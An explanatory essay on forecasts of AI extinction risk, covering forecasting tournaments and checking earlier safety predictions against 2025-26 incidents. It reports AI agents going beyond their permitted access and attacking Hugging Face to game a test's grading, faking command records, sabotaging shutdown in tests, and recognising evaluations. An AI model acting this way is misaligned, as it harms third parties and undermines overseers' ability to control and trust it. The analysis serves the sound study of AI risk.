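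One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Suppose good forecasters are right 70 per cent of the time and poor ones 50 per cent. Someone who thinks a researcher is equally likely to be either, then sees him get one forecast wrong, should lower the chance that he is good from 50 per cent to 37.5 per cent. A good forecaster who has made fifty predictions will also have about fifteen failures for critics to choose from. People remember Hinton's remark about radiologists because it was striking and wrong. To score these five researchers fairly, somebody would have to collect all their forecasts before looking at the results, and would probably find most of them too vague to use.

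### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a forecasting tournament, everyone answers the same questions at the same time, so nobody can later pick out only the embarrassing answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters recruited with the forecasting company Good Judgment, and the others were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and biology. They first forecast alone, then shared their reasons in teams and revised their estimates. The organisers paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuading others.

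Accounts of the tournament differ on the size of the two groups. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's post on biological risks gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The post must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the question about AI. Only about 30 of the 80 experts were AI experts.

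| Median estimate | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Its figures are easy to misquote. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), even the institute's research director at one point gave the estimates for extinction from AI as 6 and 1 per cent. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause, and the 6 per cent comes from all the experts, not only those in AI.

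The AI experts' 3 per cent comes from 29 people, who were not a random sample of their field. The Forecasting Research Institute advertised the tournament partly through organisations that work on existential risk. Readers who discussed its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider AI one of the world's most serious problems. About half the experts also dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is better for comparing two groups of interested people than for measuring what AI researchers believe.

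The eightfold gap between 3 and 0.38 per cent comes only partly from disagreement about whether AI will become powerful. After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that by 2070 there would be AI able to replace human labour cheaply in every job. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 per cent. So even when both groups imagined the same technology, the experts thought extinction six times as likely. The gap narrowed further for extinction by 2200, with medians of 3 and 7 per cent.

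Four months of argument barely changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most convinced of the danger gave unusually extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were, which counts against their judgement of other people but doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

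Several participants gave more mundane explanations for the lack of agreement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted to set up calls because he had never seen a written comment thread change anyone's mind on such a complicated subject.

Small probabilities are also hard to state. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, those who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the tournament's participants would have been less affected, because the superforecasters were used to probabilities and most of the experts had already thought about the risks, but nobody has tested this on them. If answering in odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor even a hundredth as large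 as the public's, their 3 per cent could have been 0.0003 per cent.

### What 38 questions can detect

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's. But individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard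 deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the progress that occurred. The first three rows are tests for language models.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
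| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had given all four results a higher probability. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four probability ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They aren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected, which raised scores on every test. If we count the four results as a single surprise, the evidence favours the experts by about 3 to 1.

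The experts on climate technology, however, did worse than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have done better because they were optimistic about their own subject when it happened to be advancing quickly.

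The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk depended partly on expecting slow AI progress, and their forecasts were least accurate about that progress. A reader who had relied on those estimates should therefore raise her own. But if she still trusts the superforecasters about everything except the pace of AI, she has no reason to go much above 1 per cent, the estimate they gave assuming human-level AI by 2070.

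The institute also compared people's accuracy on short-term forecasts with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Worried people were about as accurate as calm ones.

Only a strong relationship would have been likely to show up, though. Each person's score depends on luck as well as skill, particularly with so few questions. Suppose that a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would then appear as a correlation of about 0.15 between scores and worry. With 120 people, we can't distinguish a correlation from zero unless it is at least about 0.18. These figures are invented, but a real and fairly important difference could go unnoticed in this way.

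The choice of questions made it even harder to tell which side was more accurate. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy as well as AI, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen. When an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1 per cent and 3 per cent get almost the same score. The two sides also agreed much more about nearer-term AI outcomes than about the risks, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. If worried and calm forecasters make the same prediction for 2025, we can't use the outcome to decide which of them to believe about 2100.

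Other ways of identifying the better forecasters give conflicting results. Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict other people's estimates, favoured those who gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, against 3 per cent for all the AI experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better because they predicted one another well, which may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members have often talked. However, a reader of the institute's announcement noted that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent recent record, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He had only a handful of such examples and admitted that he might have noticed them because he agreed with them.

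More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts 9 per cent. If he does say so, the experts' lead in accuracy on AI progress will be much larger than it is now.

### What the two sides disagree about

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023 to find out why the tournament had failed to produce agreement, and published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, including nine superforecasters. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked to one another on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

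Both groups estimated the probability of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Even that movement was not all due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

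Poor communication doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't explain it either. The organisers asked participants to find "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

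That figure is so small mainly because the sceptics gave the finding only a 1 per cent chance. If it happened, they would raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it didn't, they would lower it only to about 0.09 per cent. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without such a finding. So the sceptics would take the finding seriously as a sign of danger, but arguments alone, without a demonstration, had not convinced them.

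Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 per cent chance and the concerned group 88 per cent. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that even an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone, that few AI systems would develop goals that led to human extinction, and that society would respond better to signs of danger than the concerned group expected.

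The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes. These included extinction, but also the loss of half the world's population and a lasting fall in human well-being to a very low level, so the sceptics' 30 per cent is not an estimate for extinction alone. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Much of the disagreement between the groups was about whether the danger would come this century.

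These differences came from two starting points that no forecast for 2030 could test. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Each starting point is a choice of reference class, and a reader can accept both observations without knowing which one applies to AI.

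One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks this is mostly sensible, since if people whose judgement you trust change their views, they have probably learned something. It also means the estimates within each camp tend to move together.

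## Have the nearer-term dangers that researchers predicted appeared?

Researchers who warn of extinction have also predicted what AI systems would do long before they could threaten human survival, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Predictions that systems would cheat and gain unauthorized access held up well in 2025 and 2026, better than predictions that people would do great harm with the early language models.

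### What makes a prediction count

A correct prediction strongly supports a warning only if the critics thought it much less likely to come true. Suppose worried researchers had given an 80 per cent chance that AI agents would break into computers without permission by 2026, and sceptics had given it 20 per cent. When it happened, the likelihood ratio would have been 4 in the worried researchers' favour. If the sceptics had said 70 per cent, because badly tested software often does things its makers never intended, the ratio would have been only 1.14. Hardly anybody on either side gave percentages, so readers have to judge from their writing how likely they thought such events were.

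In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and stop anyone from corrupting the way they measure success. He said these tendencies would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A well-behaved system can't prove him wrong, because he gave no date and his defenders can say that the system isn't advanced enough or that its makers counteracted the tendencies.

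Nick Bostrom made a similar list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the goals he expected included greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak because that serves its purposes, then stops once it is strong enough to get its way. If he is right, we may learn little from a system's good behaviour in tests.

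*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose six authors included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, is closer to engineering. It uses the example of a cleaning robot that might damage its surroundings as a side effect of its work, or find a way to collect its reward without cleaning anything. The second problem, called reward hacking, was already familiar in 2016, so it was safe to predict more of it. That year, OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race but went round in circles hitting the same targets for points.

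The bolder prediction was that the problem would become more dangerous as systems grew more capable. Many critics expected the opposite. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker ridiculed the idea of a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people asked it to do. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog, said that a news article that took such dangers seriously was misguided.

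### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and retrieve hidden data by exploiting one specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

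Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated marker to read the record of each run and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked. OpenAI wasn't using such a marker, so the agents could have got full marks at any time by submitting what they already had.

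Misunderstanding doesn't explain the break-in. The instructions clearly limited the agents to the specified weakness, and many wrote that what they were doing was out of scope. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that wrote "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", paused, and then carried on after another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, but of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Pinker was right that a capable machine would understand its instructions, but many of these agents disregarded them anyway.

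As Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted, the agents also acquired resources. They collected passwords, administrator rights and other people's computing power, much of it because it might be useful to the group later. Omohundro's other predictions fit less well. He expected agents to protect themselves, but some volunteered for experiments that were likely to wreck their own runs, so that the others could learn from the result. He also expected agents to guard the measure of their success against corruption, but these agents spent days trying to corrupt it. Omohundro might answer that an agent doesn't really value a test's marking scheme, but then his prediction couldn't be checked until somebody found out what the agent does value.

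### How much of it did the test cause?

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks could not be solved by permitted methods. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could do their work honestly mostly had no reason to look for help.

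OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The monitoring system it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These are the company's own measurements, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Even at the lower rate, the total number of break-ins could remain similar if customers run 100 times as many agents.

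Training seems to have contributed too. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier and was as much a failure of alignment (getting the model to pursue what its makers want) as of security. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had rewarded it. This is close to what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described. It is also a mundane explanation, since it requires no goal beyond a good score. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

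METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. They did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which The Decoder lists among the questions METR wants independent researchers to answer after such incidents.

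### Other cases of agents exceeding their authority

The UK's AI Security Institute had a smaller incident in the same month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Willison reports that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no harm.

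The agents' instructions explain more of what happened here than at OpenAI. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to Out-Law, had switched off some safeguards and had not told the agents explicitly what they were forbidden to do online. It is hard to believe that a government institute would report its own mistake as a publicity stunt for the models. Some commentators did wonder whether the incidents were one, though, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test conditions as "deliberately permissive".

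METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and METR believes that most of the 24 cases it took from public documents happened in real use. In 25 of the cases, the agent exceeded its task and did something to hide it. In five, the deception might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. The list can't show how common such behaviour is, because METR chose the cases it found most interesting and companies may not have noticed or reported the worst ones.

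The agents at OpenAI came closer to hiding evidence. They developed a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain false entries of this kind. All the ones METR found were small trials, and the record still showed the steps needed to set up the trick.

Results from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour need to be interpreted more cautiously. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, told models that their computer would shut down partway through a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then stated explicitly that shutting down mattered more than finishing the problems, and the resistance disappeared. It therefore seems to have come mostly from a conflict between two instructions,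 rather than from the drive to self-protection that Omohundro predicted.

Models can also often tell when somebody is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would have picked out the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In the same year OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, which could account for some of the improvement. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system that can tell when it is safe to misbehave, so this ability is one of the conditions he described, though not the turn itself.

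| Prediction | Made by | Record by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems exploit flaws in their objectives, more dangerously as they improve | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Right |
| Systems seek resources and access | Omohundro, Bostrom | Right in some tests, in order to finish a task |
| Systems protect themselves | Omohundro, Bostrom | Mixed, and instructions explain much of it |
| Systems guard their measure of success | Omohundro | Mostly the reverse |
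| Systems behave well until they are strong enough not to | Bostrom | Models recognise tests, but nobody has seen a turn |

The misbehaviour seen so far counts slightly against a treacherous turn. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, and did not try to hide them. A system pretending to cooperate until it was powerful enough to act would not have done that. Bostrom's prediction was about much more capable systems, though, so it remains open.

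### GPT-2 and the elections of 2024

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger it described did not appear after the full release either, so this was a false alarm about that model, and people often cite it as the first from AI researchers. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, and nobody there had said that GPT-2 could kill anyone. The warning was also more premature than baseless, because later models did fill parts of the internet with machine-written spam.

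In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked false information as the most serious global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI and the number of countries about to vote. Some of what they feared happened. Before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay at home. But nobody has shown that AI changed the result of a major election that year. Meta said AI-made content was less than 1 per cent of the election misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its services. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in elections and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. For most of the rest, someone could have made something just as misleading cheaply without AI.

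These findings don't rule out a small effect on voters, which would be hard to detect, but they do show that the experts' worst fears for 2024 were exaggerated. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers a month after the American election, far more were still seriously concerned about false information than about a powerful AI with badly set goals, though there has so far been less evidence to justify the concern about false information.

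### Can AI teach a beginner to make a virus?

One way AI could lead to human extinction is by helping people make a biological weapon. Language models do well in written tests of virology, and many researchers inferred that they would help beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this inference with a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off, and the others could use only the internet.

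Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People with AI did better in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They also tended to complete more steps of a task before getting stuck. The researchers pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

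Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with AI would succeed, and 12 per cent of those without. If the true rate with AI had been 27 per cent, that group would have had four or fewer successes in only about one in a million trials. But the forecasters overestimated the success rates of both groups, because the work was much harder than they thought. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still consistent with the trial's results. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. It is good evidence against a large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but very little evidence against a moderate one.

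The participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much AI helped. As the weeks passed, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful source. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case. The trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but some participants barely used the models, which have since improved. The null result therefore weakens the warnings about 2025, but it provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer, or about later systems.

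### A search for failed predictions of doom

At a conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. A writer who shares the advocates' worries decided to check both claims.

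The writer found nobody credible who had predicted that Guo's examples, trains and overhead electric wires, would end the world. Victorian doctors did speculate that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared the wires after a series of deaths.

To test Roose's claim, the writer looked at several articles and posts that accused AI safety advocates of false alarms, and found that none cited a specific failed prediction. The writer then asked on Twitter for examples of AI catastrophes that someone had predicted would happen by a date now past, or would come from a model now known to be safe. No reply met that standard. The closest example was a 2023 report by The Future Society, which classed models above a certain size as able to threaten humanity's existence if their goals went badly wrong. Companies had already released models of that size without disaster. The report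 recommended rules and didn't predict a catastrophe, so the writer counted it as a mistake that makes people distrust warnings, rather than as a failed prediction. Someone also said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that every model above the same size risked extinction, and had since deleted the claim, but the writer couldn't confirm this.

The search was weak because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, most of the writer's followers were on the same side, and the writer alone decided what counted. Old documents would have been a better place to look. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky, one of the movement's founders, argued that advanced nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default. That prediction failed, though it wasn't about AI. Readers of the essay pointed to a different kind of exaggeration. A popular account had described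 a laboratory experiment in a way that, according to one of the researchers, implied the model had tried to escape in the real world. Another reader replied that the account mostly repeated the researcher's own words.

The search is some evidence against a string of failed dates, because accusers who knew of one would probably have named the dates. But we should expect the same result if most people who warn of extinction avoid giving dates. The writer did give one, and thinks it will be fair to say that the advocates cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists by about 2035.

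### How the sceptics' predictions did

Sceptics were right that AI would have little effect on elections, and some made that prediction in advance. Most commentators expected a large effect, but Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that AI would make little difference because false stories were already plentiful and the hard part was getting people to read and believe them.

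Their predictions about how AI systems would behave were less accurate. In a public argument with Stuart Russell in 2019, LeCun said that designers who noticed unforeseen bad behaviour could prevent it by adding a term to the system's objective, and would have to be rather incompetent not to. OpenAI has worked hard to find and correct reward hacks, and the ones it finds have become more complex. Ordinary safeguards would have reduced the July behaviour a hundredfold, which supports LeCun's view that engineers can control the problem, but not his view that it would be simple.

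In the same year, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI would have no urge to dominate people, because it had not evolved and so had no survival instinct. The July agents showed no wish to dominate anyone, and many risked their own runs, but they still broke into a company's computers to pass a test. LeCun and Zador had answered a weaker version of Omohundro's argument, which never relied on instinct.

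### From misbehaviour to extinction

Learning that one step of an argument is true raises a reader's estimate of the conclusion by a limited amount, which depends on how likely she already thought that step was. Suppose she gave a 50 per cent chance that capable AI agents would knowingly break rules to reach a goal, and a 4 per cent chance of extinction if they did, making her overall estimate 2 per cent. When she learns that they do, her estimate rises to 4 per cent, provided that her view of the later steps stays the same. If she had started with the same overall estimate but been 90 per cent sure of the first step, it would rise only to 2.2 per cent. Someone who had given the first step a 5 per cent chance should multiply his estimate of extinction by 20, although that estimate may have been close to zero.

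Several later steps remain untested, including whether agents would pursue a goal of their own across many tasks and whether they would knowingly kill people for it. The agents seen so far were mostly trying to finish their current task. The July agents did not harm anyone's health, and some refused even to break into a company's servers.

It is also unclear whether agents could keep running if people tried hard to stop them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge, but could not make it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. Participating companies could withdraw without anyone being told, so the report may give too favourable a picture. In July, agents that lost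 access to Hugging Face mostly noted that their passwords had stopped working, and some waited. Others then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network before staff stopped them about a week later.

The last two steps to extinction are the largest. An AI system would have to become able to overpower governments and armies that were trying to stop it, and then kill everyone, including people in remote places who posed no threat to it. No incident in 2025 or 2026 tested either step, and no safe experiment could fully test them. METR and others can measure some of the abilities involved, such as copying a system to new computers or evading a shutdown. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026.
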